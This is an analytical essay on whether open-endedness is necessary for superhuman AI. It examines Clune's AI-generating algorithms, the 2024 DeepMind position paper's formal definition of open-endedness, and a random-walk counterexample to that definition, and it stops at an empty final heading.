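# Is open-endedness necessary for superhuman AI, and could such a system's options be listed in advance?

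## What is open-endedness, and what is it said to be necessary for?

A system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. The standard examples are biological evolution and human technology. Researchers call the products *artifacts*, and these can be species, patents, proofs, computer programs or ways of playing a game. The *observer* is the person, group or machine whose predictions determine whether the artifacts count as new and learnable. Some AI researchers think that no AI could surpass humanity without being open-ended. The most direct statement of this view is *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind position paper by Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024). The word "essential" in its title covers three different claims.

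Evolution has been producing new organisms for about four billion years. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, cite an estimate of roughly a trillion species of microbe alone. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, ask readers to view evolution as a programmer would, as a single run of one algorithm that has produced all of life and is still going. Ordinary programs stop when they find an answer or get stuck. Evolution seems to keep going partly because its solutions create new problems. Trees, for example, were a solution to the problem of surviving and reproducing, but they also made it possible for an animal to live off leaves several metres up, as giraffes do.

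Human culture is the other clear case. Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022), in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, call a system open-ended if it can produce a continuous stream of new things with no limit set beforehand. Human technology appears to meet this definition. Animal traditions also build up over time. Humpback whale songs spread between groups and grow more complex, and chimpanzees have used tools for thousands of years, perhaps millions, according to ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024). Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, therefore argue that open-endedness, rather than accumulation, sets human culture apart. If they are right, a system can keep improving for a very long time without being open-ended.

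(No one can observe "no limit", of course. Four billion years without a halt is good evidence about evolution, and it is still only evidence.)

### From artificial life to AI

The term "open-endedness" comes from artificial life, a field that tries to recreate features of living things in software, hardware and chemistry. Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024) trace its history in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*. The phrase "open-ended evolution" was in print by 1991, and in 2000 Mark Bedau and others listed the question of what is inevitable in such evolution among the field's grand challenges. Researchers usually built a virtual world, filled it with creatures or programs that reproduce with variation, and watched how long new kinds kept appearing. Standish (2002) notes in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* that two of the best-known worlds, Tierra and Avida, produced a rich variety of organisms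 at first, but new kinds gradually stopped appearing.

Open-endedness proved awkward to measure. In 1992 Bedau introduced a set of "activity statistics" to measure it, and one artificial world, Alastair Channon's Geb, eventually met the test's highest standard. Yet Stanley and colleagues concede that anyone watching could see how far these worlds were from nature, since creatures learned to chase each other or to grow faster and little else of interest happened. Researchers also defined open-endedness differently. Some required endless new forms, while others required complexity that can rise indefinitely. A system can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. Packard and colleagues, for example, describe a simple system by Arend Hintze that generates new entities forever, all of them statistically much alike. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*,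 Zhu and Van Roy (2026) write that the subject still has no coherent definition, and they find the one that Hughes and colleagues based on novelty and learnability inadequate too.

Meanwhile, the idea was spreading beyond biology. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley devised an algorithm called novelty search, which selects candidates only for how much they differ from what the search has already found, not for how well they perform. They tried it on simulated two-legged robots that could not yet walk. It produced robots that walked, on average, significantly better than those from a search that selected for walking. Stanley and colleagues argue that this is because a search for improvement discards any stepping stone that brings no immediate gain.

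Novelty search also stops finding new behaviors, usually within days, because there are only so many interesting ways to walk. It has no way to enlarge the set of things it could find. In 2017, Jonathan Brant and Stanley tried to provide one by evolving mazes and maze-solving robots together, so that each new maze is a new problem for the robots. Stanley and colleagues suggest that with enough computing power and a billion years, the mazes might grow to the size of the solar system. They are not sure that this would count as open-endedness in the fullest sense, and the doubt seems fair, since the result would still be a maze. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) make the same distinction for AI, between searching within a space and changing the space. They give new concepts as examples of changing the space. With the concept of number, apples, chairs and people could all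 be described in the same way, and with "entropy", scientists could describe regularities that they couldn't see in older frameworks.

The 2017 essay by Stanley, Lehman and Soros presented these ideas to a general audience of programmers and made two tentative suggestions about AI. The first is that an open-ended algorithm could be "a path to AI, or the path to AI", because open-ended evolution produced human intelligence. The second is that open-endedness may be part of what intelligence is, because people invent new tasks as well as solving existing ones. In 2019 Jeff Clune turned the first suggestion into a research programme by proposing "AI-generating algorithms", which would learn automatically how to produce general AI. By 2024 Hughes and colleagues had raised the target from general to superhuman AI and dropped most of the hedging.

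### Five terms from machine learning

The arguments rely on a small stock of technical terms.

A *foundation model* is a large model that developers train on broad data, such as text from the internet, and then adapt to many uses. The models behind chatbots are familiar examples. In the basic form of this training, the dataset is fixed, so nothing the model does changes which data it trains on next.

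In *reinforcement learning*, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more. Because its actions affect the data it learns from, it has to divide its effort between actions that already bring reward and others it might learn from.

*Self-play* is reinforcement learning in which a system trains against copies of itself. The opponent improves as the learner does, so it always remains difficult but beatable. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned partly this way, and related programs have reached or passed human level at chess, shogi and several video games.

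A *training environment* is the world, usually simulated, in which such a system acts. It determines what the system can do and which tasks it faces. Some environments are very large. XLand2, a three-dimensional world that DeepMind built, contains 25 billion task variants, and the training procedure selects those that the system being trained can learn the most from.

*Evolutionary search* keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes altered copies, retains the better or more unusual ones and repeats. The alterations used to be random, but foundation models can now propose them. DeepMind's FunSearch, for example, uses a foundation model in this way to evolve programs that express new mathematical results.

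None of these methods is inherently open-ended. Reinforcement learning in a small maze, for example, ends when the agent has learned the maze. But in every method listed after the foundation model, the system generates data through its own activity, and much of the argument about necessity depends on whether this difference from the foundation model is decisive.

### Two bars for "superhuman"

Artificial superhuman intelligence, or ASI, has two definitions in current use, and they are a long way apart.

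Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rank AI systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. "Superhuman" means outperforming 100% of humans. They class AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, as superhuman but narrow, because it outperforms all humans at that one task. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would do so across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Hughes and colleagues adopt this standard.

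Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, set a higher bar. They define an ASI as a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks that people care about. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI should reliably do better, and perhaps ten times faster. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because better tools make people more capable, and a group with no limit on its tools could in principle build an ASI first and let it do the work. They consider current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to qualify.

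The claim that open-endedness is necessary looks more plausible when the bar for superhuman AI is higher. Tens of thousands of experts working for a decade amount to a research field, and research fields invent concepts and instruments as they go. A system that has to outperform a whole field at nearly everything would probably have to invent things too. It is less obvious that a system must do this to outperform each individual human at a wide range of tasks, and the 2024 argument relies on this lower bar.

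### Three claims of necessity

The *definitional claim* is that any superhuman AI is open-ended because of what "superhuman" means. Hughes and colleagues argue in their introduction that individuals and societies accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, and that an ASI can by definition do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They conclude that an ASI must be open-ended. The argument needs the further premise that sustained invention is one of those tasks.

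The *training claim* is that only an open-ended process, not training on a fixed body of data, can produce superhuman AI. Hughes and colleagues believe that the gains from scaling up models on passively collected data will soon level off, short of ASI. Their own claim is weaker than the training claim, however. They accept that any future ASI will have been trained on some definite body of data, which someone could in principle have assembled, but they think it unlikely that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance.

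That concession brings them close to the *speed claim*, that an open-ended process is the most likely or fastest way to such AI. They also make this claim themselves, since they think "the fastest path to ASI" will imitate the scientific method, with a system that forms hypotheses, tests them and learns from the results.

Cooking shows how the three claims differ. The definitional claim would be that the best cook in the world must invent dishes. A sceptic might point to a cook who makes every known dish better than anyone alive but has never invented one. Whether that person is the best cook depends on what "best cook" means, so tasting the food can't settle it. The training claim would be that nobody gets that good from cookbooks, only by experimenting. This could be true of the cook who never invents anything, if perfecting the old dishes took years of experiment, and false of a great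 inventor who had simply read enough. If one person did get that good by reading for thirty years, the training claim would be false, but the speed claim could still be true, since experimenting might have taught the same things in ten.

The training claim implies the speed claim, because the only way to build something is also the fastest way, but the speed claim doesn't support the training claim. The definitional claim is about the finished system, not how to build it.

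Evolution is an open-ended process that produced human intelligence, which shows that open-endedness can lead to intelligence but not that it is necessary. Stanley and colleagues remark that nobody would take birds to be the only possible form of flight. They mean that nature need not be the only open-ended system, but the same reasoning applies to nature's way of making minds. An open-ended process also does not guarantee an open-ended product. If Morgan and Feldman are right, evolution has produced many species with cultures but only one whose culture is open-ended.

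### Why a list matters

Some safety plans name dangers beforehand. Morris and colleagues describe an early one, the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2023. It sorts AI systems into levels, modeled on the safety levels for biological laboratories, and for each level it identifies dangerous capabilities and sets out containment and deployment measures. Such a plan presumes some advance knowledge of the system's *options*, the courses of action it could carry out from its current situation.

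The same paper says it is "impossible to enumerate" everything that a sufficiently general intelligence could achieve, which is consistent with its proposal for a test to which people keep adding tasks. A plan needs to cover only the dangerous options, and it may be enough to name them by kind, just as a building code requires fire doors without listing every possible fire. But open-endedness makes even this limited approach harder. Hughes and colleagues point out that an open-ended foundation model's output will by definition appear novel, and they want decision-makers to be ready to adapt the rules quickly and after the event.

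How much open-endedness would complicate writing rules for ASI depends on which claim of necessity is true. If the definitional claim is true, every ASI would keep surprising its observers, including the people who write the rules. If only the training claim is true, the surprises might occur only during training, and evaluators could examine a finished system that no longer changes. If only the speed claim is true, developers could choose a more predictable route, though it would take longer.

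Artificial-life researchers ran into a version of the listing problem long ago, when they tried to count novelties. Packard and colleagues explain that researchers can gather statistics only on kinds of entity they have specified in advance, which are therefore not new. A common workaround is to define a huge space of possible entities and start the population in a small corner of it, which works until the population fills the space. Bedau and colleagues instead had an algorithm learn clusters of technology from patents as they came in, so each new kind got a category only after it had appeared. That is good enough for studying the history of technology, but a safety plan may need the category before the new kind appears.

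## Did the AI-generating-algorithms proposal claim necessity?

The proposal did not claim necessity. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) made the speed claim, arguing that an algorithm that learns for itself how to produce general AI would probably succeed before human engineers did, though he called his uncertainty about this high. The claim concerns general AI, which he took to mean AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter, rather than superhuman AI specifically. Still, some of his arguments seem able to support a stronger conclusion, and defenders of the training claim would need similar arguments.

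### The manual path and the learned one

Clune contrasted his proposal with what he called the manual path, which he thought nearly all machine-learning researchers were following, mostly without saying so. In the first phase of the manual path, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and a typical paper introduces a new block or improves an old one. Clune's list of candidate blocks, which he called very partial, has nearly sixty entries, including attention mechanisms (which let a network weight some parts of its input more than others), planning and theory of mind. In the second phase, somebody has to combine the right versions of all these blocks into one machine.

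He thought that researchers rarely confronted the second phase. A block may work well with some blocks and badly with others, and when a machine with dozens of learned parts fails, it is hard to tell which part to fix. The successful combinations he cited had joined about six to thirteen blocks. Finishing the job might take an effort like the Apollo programme, with a very large team working for years, whereas science mostly rewards small teams that publish a few papers a year.

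An AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) would learn the blocks and their arrangement instead. Clune was optimistic partly because of the field's history. For decades, computer vision researchers wrote the rules for detecting edges and textures by hand, and used a learning algorithm only to decide how to use the results. From about 2012, they had enough data and computing power to learn the whole system, and the learned systems were better. By 2019, search algorithms had also designed networks that beat the best human designs at classifying images. Clune expected learning to replace hand design in the rest of machine learning too.

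The proposal has three "pillars". The first is to learn the *architecture*, meaning the way the parts of a neural network connect.

The second is to learn the *learning algorithm*, using two nested loops. In the inner loop, a network learns a task. The outer loop adjusts the network according to how well it learned many different tasks, so that it learns the next one faster. The model is evolution, an extremely slow outer loop that produced brains that learn quickly. An outer loop can waste enormous amounts of data and still produce a system that needs very little data to learn.

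The third pillar is to generate the *environments* that the system learns from. The outer loop needs tasks in a useful order, which depends on what the learner can already do. Clune wanted an algorithm to supply and order the tasks too. He considered this pillar the hardest and least studied part of the proposal, and it is the part that involves open-endedness.

(An AI-GA would not start from nothing. Researchers would still choose, say, the type of artificial neuron, and Clune's bet was that they would need to find fewer such ingredients than on the manual path. He added that if the manual path turned out to need only a few simple principles, this would vindicate the AI-GA approach. That makes his prediction rather hard to refute, because the easiest way for the manual path to win would count as a win for the other side.)

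### Why not aim at intelligence directly?

The obvious way to generate environments is to pick a test of intelligence and keep the environments that make learners better at it. Clune calls this the target-task approach, and it can work. His group trained one network to produce training data for another, with recognizing handwritten digits as the target. The data looked nothing like digits to a human, but the second network learned to recognize real digits from it four times faster than from the standard set of real examples.

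General intelligence is much further from where a learner starts, and Clune expects a target that distant to fail. It may give the learner no signal. In an example he takes from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, someone tries to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting the ones that do best on IQ tests. All the bacteria score zero, so the breeder has nothing to select on until there is an organism about as intelligent as a human child.

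Clune thinks a misleading signal is worse. If a government in 1900 had wanted a microwave oven and had paid engineers for devices that heated food faster and faster, they would have built hotter stoves. Each stove would have been an improvement, but none would have brought them closer to a microwave oven, because the technology for that came from radar. Anyone who proposed to work on radar would have lost their funding, since early radar research didn't help heat food. The engineers would have got stuck on a *local optimum*, a design that no small change improves, although much better designs exist elsewhere. Clune makes the same point about clean energy. Nuclear power began with a physicist thinking about beams of light, and nobody a few centuries ago would have reached it by looking for fuels that gave off slightly less carbon.

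Clune's alternative is to generate an ever-growing set of environments and solutions to them, with no final target. He expects general AI to emerge eventually as the solution to one of these environments, much as human intelligence emerged through evolution. A solution to one problem can also help solve another, as when radar technology led to the microwave oven, so Clune wants algorithms to move candidate solutions between problems, which he calls *goal switching*. His group made an early attempt at this approach with POET, an algorithm that invents obstacle courses while training simulated robots to cross them. He says nobody would have to define general intelligence beforehand, because people would recognize it when they saw it.

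This is a good argument against aiming at a remote target from scratch, but a weaker one for having no targets. The radar engineers were trying to detect ships and aircraft, and they made steady progress. The microwave oven could appear only because somebody was working toward a different target and somebody noticed the other use. Clune's own algorithms are closer to this than to a search with no targets, since they reward performance within each environment in the ordinary way.

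The strength of the stepping-stone argument also depends on how far AI developers are from general AI when they start. Clune compares the manual path to the Apollo programme, which reached its single target because engineers already had rockets by the 1960s. Clune accepts that targets are useful when there is less left to learn. The argument is therefore weaker now than it was in 2019, because developers start much closer to general AI.

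### Go and poetry

Clune accepts that self-play, which seems to offer endless new challenges without anyone designing them, had produced great successes in Go and the video game Dota. But he says no amount of it will produce an agent that can write poetry, drive, invent flying machines or do science, because the opponents change while the world they play in stays fixed. A Go board, for example, neither rewards writing poetry nor makes it possible.

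Clune is surely right about Go, but the problem may be that the environment is small rather than that it is fixed. The laws of physics have stayed the same for four billion years, and life on Earth still finds new things to do. Clune partly grants this. He allows that a single environment could contain a whole curriculum, and says the difference between many environments and one complex one might ultimately be semantic.

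In 2019 Clune grouped text generation with Go and image recognition, as tasks on which no amount of computing would suddenly produce a sentient system. Whether or not that holds for sentience, models that learned to generate text from existing human writing now write poetry, so text has turned out to be a much larger world than a Go board. The Go example therefore shows only that a narrow world limits what a system can learn in it. The training claim also requires that the world keep growing, which the example does not show.

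### How far the 2019 paper goes

Clune says explicitly that either path could come first. He leaned toward the AI-GA, which he also thought was more dangerous, but he conceded that the manual path uses computing power more efficiently and so has an advantage while computing power is scarce. He argued that even someone who gave the AI-GA a 1% to 5% chance of coming first should want to invest in it accordingly, so his case for funding it does not require it to be likely, let alone necessary.

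He also distinguished AI-GAs from open-ended algorithms. Someone could set an AI-GA the goal of passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince people in conversation that it is human. The algorithm would halt once it produced a system that passed, so it would have generated general AI without being open-ended. Conversely, an algorithm that composed endlessly inventive music would be open-ended but might never produce general AI.

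The Turing test example is in slight tension with the stepping-stone argument. If distant targets mislead a search, an algorithm that targets the Turing test would probably get stuck long before passing it. Clune probably thinks such an algorithm is possible but unlikely to work. Defending the training claim would require showing that distant targets always fail and that the manual path fails too, and Clune argues for neither.

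The example concerns only the process that produces the AI. After that process halts, the AI might or might not go on inventing things for centuries. Clune expects general AI to speed up scientific discovery in unpredictable ways, but he does not argue that it would have to, so he gives the definitional claim no real support.

The manual path also involves open-endedness, because it is science, and science is a standard example of an open-ended process. If engineers assembled general AI block by block, an open-ended process would still have produced it, only not one running on a computer. In that sense, the training claim is true of everything people have ever invented. To be worth arguing about, the claim has to mean that the open-ended process takes place in the system's own training.

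### What evolution proves

Clune's other reason for optimism is that evolution, a remarkably unintelligent algorithm, has already produced the human mind from the simplest replicators. He therefore calls learning as much as possible "the only approach that we are certain can work".

Still, evolution's success in producing intelligence does not rule out other methods. Evolution began without engineers or written knowledge to learn from, so the history of life cannot show how well a process with both would do.

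Evolution is weaker evidence than it looks, even for the claim that the route works, because it is a single run. Any species that wonders where its intelligence came from will find a process that succeeded, even if life on a million other planets never got past algae. Clune hopes people will one day learn from AI-GAs how likely intelligence is to emerge under the right conditions, which implies that nobody knows yet. He also says that researchers do not know all the ingredients that made evolution so effective. It was open-ended, but it also had a whole planet and a very long time.

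The most serious difficulty is the amount of computation required. Evolution worked on a planetary scale, and an AI-GA would have to be an abridged version that runs on the computers of the next few decades. Clune replies that researchers will work out what role environments played in evolution and reproduce it with orders of magnitude less computation. He also cites an observation by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, that simple methods which can use ever more computing power tend to do best in the long run. Clune writes that he would be much more confident that the AI-GA would come first if vastly more computing power appeared tomorrow, but he leaves open whether enough will arrive in time.

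Sutton's observation and the history of computer vision support learned systems over hand-built ones, but they are much weaker evidence for open-ended learning over learning with a target. The vision systems that became dominant after 2012 learned from fixed collections of labeled photographs, and their designers judged them by a score on a single test. Their success is good evidence for learning architectures and learning algorithms, but hardly any evidence for generating environments without a target.

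### Borrowing from human culture

Clune has since found another way to economize on computing power. In 2019 he mentioned, as one interesting possibility, that an AI-GA could draw on the internet. A few years later he was giving human data a much larger part. Clune, in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning via Quality Diversity, Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms*, a talk from around the time of his 2022 work on learning from video, named pre-training as a likely essential ingredient of AI-GAs, next to open-ended algorithms. (That makes open-endedness probably essential to AI-GAs, which is a step beyond 2019, but it does not make AI-GAs essential to general AI.)

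The video work taught a network to play the computer game Minecraft. Making a diamond pickaxe takes a human about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions, so a system that acts at random will almost never manage it. In his lecture slides, *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Clune explains that the team first trained the network to imitate about 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing, using a second network to infer which keys the players had pressed. After that, ordinary reinforcement learning could teach it to make the pickaxe. Clune concludes that AI-GAs are possible without a planet-sized computer, by building on "giant human datasets".

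Human data also helps an algorithm decide which environments to generate, a problem Clune could not solve in 2019. His best suggestion then was to favor environments in which learners make progress. But a system can make steady progress at reciting more digits of pi without ever doing anything interesting. In the slides, Clune proposes asking a foundation model which tasks are interesting, since its training data includes a great deal of human conversation on that subject.

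These changes make AI-GAs more practical but weaken the older arguments for them. Evolution had no recordings of a more advanced species to learn from, so it is no longer an existence proof of exactly what Clune proposes to build. Pre-training also brings the learner closer to its target, where measuring progress toward the target can usefully guide learning. The Minecraft network had a fixed goal and reached it. Human players had already found the stepping stones and filmed themselves using them, so the exploration had taken place earlier, in human culture, and the network did not have to do it.

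The same slides contain the closest thing to a claim of necessity in Clune's work. He conjectures that "the only way to solve hard problems may be" to create other problems along the way and switch between them. If building superhuman AI is a hard problem in this sense, the conjecture comes close to the training claim, but he labels it a conjecture and hedges it with "may". The pickaxe example suggests that there are exceptions when somebody has already solved the problem, though this helps less with superhuman AI, which would have to solve problems that nobody has solved.

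### From AI-GAs to self-improving AI

The meaning of "AI-generating algorithm" (AI-GA) has also shifted. The 2019 version could halt. Gormely (2022), in *New Vector Faculty Member Jeff Clune's quest to create open-ended AI systems*, describes such algorithms as AI that endlessly improves itself, and quotes Clune's view that they "might be the fastest path" to human-like general intelligence. An abstract for a talk by Clune, from the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences (2025), describes open-ended and AI-generating algorithms together as ones in which agents can keep innovating and learning forever. More recently, Clune's *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* equates AI-GAs with self-improving AI. If an AI-GA never stops by definition, a version that halts after the Turing test no longer qualifies, but redefining the term adds nothing to what general AI requires.

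Clune wrote that statement after co-founding a company, Recursive Superintelligence, which came out of stealth in May 2026 with $650 million. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) quotes the launch announcement, in which the company says "the fastest path to superintelligence" will be AI that recursively improves itself through open-ended algorithms. The goal is now superintelligence rather than general AI, and "may" has become "will", but the claim is still about speed. Another co-founder, Tim Rocktäschel, co-wrote the 2024 position paper with "essential" in its title, yet the company claims only that this path is the fastest. According to The Decoder, it plans to start with AI research itself and then move on to other sciences.

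Clune does call it inevitable that humanity will make self-improving AI. That is a prediction about what people will do, and it could be true even if there were other ways to reach superhuman AI. Clune (2025) makes a similar prediction in the title of a talk, *The AI Scientific Revolution will be Driven by Open-Ended Algorithms*, which does not rule out that something else could have driven that revolution.

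Schlak (2026) reports in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that Clune gives self-improving AI about a 10% chance of arriving within two years and 50% within five. Clune thinks solutions to all the obstacles exist and only need refining. Zitong Yang, whose Stanford doctoral dissertation was on self-improving AI, was more doubtful in the same article. He said that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that the process may stop after the first loop if the AI cannot tell whether its change was good.

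Some evidence supports Clune. In a July 2026 announcement from Amazon, Recursive's chief executive said that the company's automated research system had outperformed years of human optimization. In the September survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) finds that systems can retain useful changes to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. Existing studies do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Even if they did, supporting the speed claim would also require comparing an open-ended process with a target-driven one that had the same computing power and started with the same human data.

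## How does the 2024 position paper define open-endedness?

Hughes and colleagues define a system as open-ended, roughly, if it will always go on to produce something harder to predict, and if watching it for longer makes any given artifact easier to predict. This definition is precise enough to test, but it also includes at least one process that hardly anyone would call open-ended.

### The two conditions

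A system produces a sequence of artifacts, $X_1, X_2, X_3, \ldots$ An observer uses a statistical model to predict any later artifact from those seen so far. A *loss function* scores each prediction, with a higher loss for a worse prediction. The observer's loss when predicting $X_T$ after seeing the first $t$ artifacts is $\ell(t,T)$. Chance may affect what the system produces, so both conditions use the expected loss, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$, which is roughly the average over many identical copies of the system.

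The system has *novelty* if, for every $t$ and every $T>t$, there is some $T'>T$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In other words, if the observer stops learning at any moment, then for any artifact produced afterward, there is a later one that the observer would predict even less well. Not every artifact has to be more surprising than the one before it.

The system has *learnability* if, for every $T$ and every $t<t'<T$,

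$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Here the artifact stays the same, and it must always become easier to predict as the observer sees more of the earlier artifacts.

The paper's everyday example is a student reading papers from another research lab. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers helps with the later ones. The student will probably ignore a paper's font and study its method closely. In the definition, the loss function represents this choice about what matters, and it is the only part that accounts for what is "interesting".

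Whether a system is open-ended therefore depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find every design new but could never learn the principles behind them. A superintelligent alien who knows all about aircraft could understand every design but would find none of them new. The system is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, who finds the designs both novel and learnable, but not for the mouse or the alien.

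Two imaginary televisions show why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. One shows random static. Once an observer has learned that every pattern is equally likely, there is nothing left to learn. The paper says this television loses its novelty at that point, but by the formula it was never novel, since at a fixed $t$ every later frame has the same expected loss. The other also shows noise, but somebody keeps switching it to a new channel with an arbitrary new distribution. Each switch may surprise the observer, but earlier channels give no information about the next one, so the system isn't learnable.

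### Time limits and memory limits

No observer watches forever. Hughes and colleagues call a system *finitely* open-ended with time horizon $\tau$ if it meets the conditions for $t$ and $T$ below $\tau$, and *infinitely* open-ended if it meets them however long the horizon. (Strictly, the last artifact before the horizon has no successor that could be more surprising, so the finite version works only if $T'$ may lie beyond the horizon. The intention is clear enough.)

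Memory also limits open-endedness. Suppose someone reads Wikipedia in order of increasing difficulty. New articles keep surprising the reader, and earlier ones help with later ones, until the reader's memory is full. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the article on the chain rule harder, so a longer history no longer helps and learnability fails. If the articles cover only a narrow subject, such as elliptic curve cryptography, novelty fails instead once the reader has understood them all.

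The paper argues that human technology has stayed open-ended for humans because people compress what they know into a form that their collective memory can hold. This leads to a second, compression-based version of the definition. The observer encodes each artifact as a string of 0s and 1s, using the history so far as a guide. The encoding may lose some detail, up to a fixed error. The sequence of artifacts is novel if there is always a later artifact that needs a longer string, and learnable if a longer history makes the string for any given artifact shorter. The paper conjectures that the two versions are equivalent under suitable conditions, but doesn't prove it.

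### AlphaGo, AdA and foundation models

AlphaGo's artifacts are the successive strategies, or policies, that it produces during training. The later policies are novel because they include winning moves that human professionals would rarely play. They are also learnable, because people who study AlphaGo's play improve their results against it, though further training still produces policies that beat those people. AlphaGo is therefore open-ended for expert human players. At some stage, its play becomes too strange for an average player to learn from. No policy would be novel to an oracle that already knew the best possible strategy.

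An open-ended system isn't necessarily thorough either. It can keep surprising experts for a long time and still miss simple strategies that beat it. Researchers have found such strategies against copies of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and even amateurs can learn them.

AdA is the agent that DeepMind trained on XLand2's 25 billion task variants. The artifacts are snapshots of the agent during training, and the observer tries to predict what each one can do. New abilities keep appearing in an order that a human can follow, because the training procedure selects tasks the agent is ready to learn from. But after about a month of training, novelty begins to level off. Hughes and colleagues conclude that AdA is finitely open-ended with a horizon of about one month, and that with ten times the computing power it would almost certainly not be open-ended. A richer world and a larger agent would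 extend the horizon. Hughes and colleagues expect POET, from Clune's group, to level off too, once its robots can cross every obstacle course it can represent.

The paper uses foundation models as an example of systems that are not open-ended. A model trained on a fixed dataset has learned the distribution of that data, so an observer could in principle learn it too, and would then stop finding the output new. The paper allows two exceptions: developers retrain models on new data, some of which comes from the models' own use, and a model can recombine ideas in its context (the text it is currently working from) if something external checks the results. Whether training on a fixed dataset could still produce superhuman AI is a separate question.

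The contrast between these examples is less clean than it looks because they use different observers. AlphaGo and AdA pass for a human observer. Foundation models fail for an observer who can model their entire training dataset, which no human can do. If the observer is always human, foundation models may pass too, and the authors admit that they can appear open-ended to people because human memory is limited. If the observer is all-knowing, AlphaGo also fails, as the oracle shows. The authors argue that a human might still notice the difference because foundation models had trouble producing solutions that were both new and correct on narrower tasks such as planning. But that difficulty was observed in the models of the time and doesn't follow from the definition.

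### A walk decided by coin flips

Start a counter at zero and flip a fair coin repeatedly. Heads adds 1 and tails subtracts 1, and the counter's position after each flip is the next artifact. The observer predicts that the counter will stay at the last position seen. This is the best available guess if the loss is the squared error, since future flips are as likely to raise the counter as to lower it. Each flip between $t$ and $T$ adds 1 to the expected squared error, so

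$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] = T-t.$$

After 100 flips, the expected loss is 10 for step 110 and 100 for step 200. Later positions are harder to predict, so the walk has novelty. After 150 flips, the expected loss for step 200 has fallen from 100 to 50, so the walk has learnability. Both properties hold at every step, because the expected loss is $T-t$, which rises with $T$ and falls with $t$. Under the definition, a coin and a counter are together infinitely open-ended, whereas AdA was open-ended for a month.

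The compression version gives much the same result. With an ideal code, an observer who has seen 100 flips needs about 2.7 bits on average to record the position at step 110 and 4.4 bits for step 200. An observer who has seen 150 flips needs only 3.9 bits for step 200.

The definition mistakenly counts new information about a system's state as learning how the system works. Someone who sees the counter at 150 flips can better predict where it will be at 200, but knows no more about how it works. Hughes and colleagues think that taking the expected loss "collapses" pure randomness, so that a noisy system cannot pass as novel. That is true of television static, because the amount of noise is the same in every frame. In the counter's random walk, the noise accumulates, and averaging doesn't remove it.

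### Could the observer care about something else?

Defenders of the definition would probably reply that this observer has chosen a silly thing to score. An observer who cared about the rule behind the walk would learn after a few hundred flips that the coin is fair, and would then find nothing new. This reply is reasonable and fits the authors' view that the loss represents what the observer finds interesting.

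Under this definition, the result also depends mostly on the loss. If the artifacts are the individual steps instead of the positions, every future step is equally unpredictable, so the sequence fails the novelty condition, like a noisy television with two pictures. Yet the steps and the positions contain the same information, since each can be calculated from the other. Whether the same coin flips count as open-ended therefore depends on whether they are recorded as positions or as steps.

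The definition requires the observer to choose the loss in advance, without any knowledge of the system, because otherwise an observer could ignore the real artifacts and score invented ones. Squared error meets this requirement. The requirement also rules out the most natural way to avoid the problem, which is to look at the walk, notice that it is boring, and choose a different loss.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that all reasonable observers might agree about which systems are open-ended. They propose observers whose predictions come to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation and favors simple ones. But such an observer would also work out that the coin is fair and, if scored on squared error, would make almost the same guesses as before. These observers could therefore all agree that the walk is open-ended, so requiring agreement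 wouldn't exclude it.

The paper proposes two more promising repairs, though for other reasons. One is to subtract from the loss an estimate of the error that comes from chance rather than ignorance. Once the observer knows that the coin is fair, all the remaining error in the walk is due to chance, so subtracting it leaves zero everywhere and the walk no longer counts as open-ended. But evolution also depends on chance, through random mutations and accidents, so some of its novelty would disappear too. For an observer who understood a system perfectly and could do any calculation, the only error left would be due to chance, so no system would be novel. That may be acceptable, since the alien in the aircraft example is in much the same position, but it makes open-endedness partly a measure of the observer's ignorance.

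The other repair concerns learnability. Instead of requiring the expected loss to fall, it requires that a longer history should only rarely make a prediction worse:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\ell(t',T) \ge \ell(t,T)\big) < \delta.$$

"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" calls this weaker and more practical, but for the walk it is stricter. An observer who has seen 101 flips instead of 100 will make a worse guess about step 200 exactly half the time, because the extra flip is as likely to lead away from the final position as toward it, so the walk fails if $\delta$ is, say, 5%. But many respectable systems might fail too, since reading one more paper can easily make a student's guess about a paper from ten years later slightly worse.

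### Counting upward

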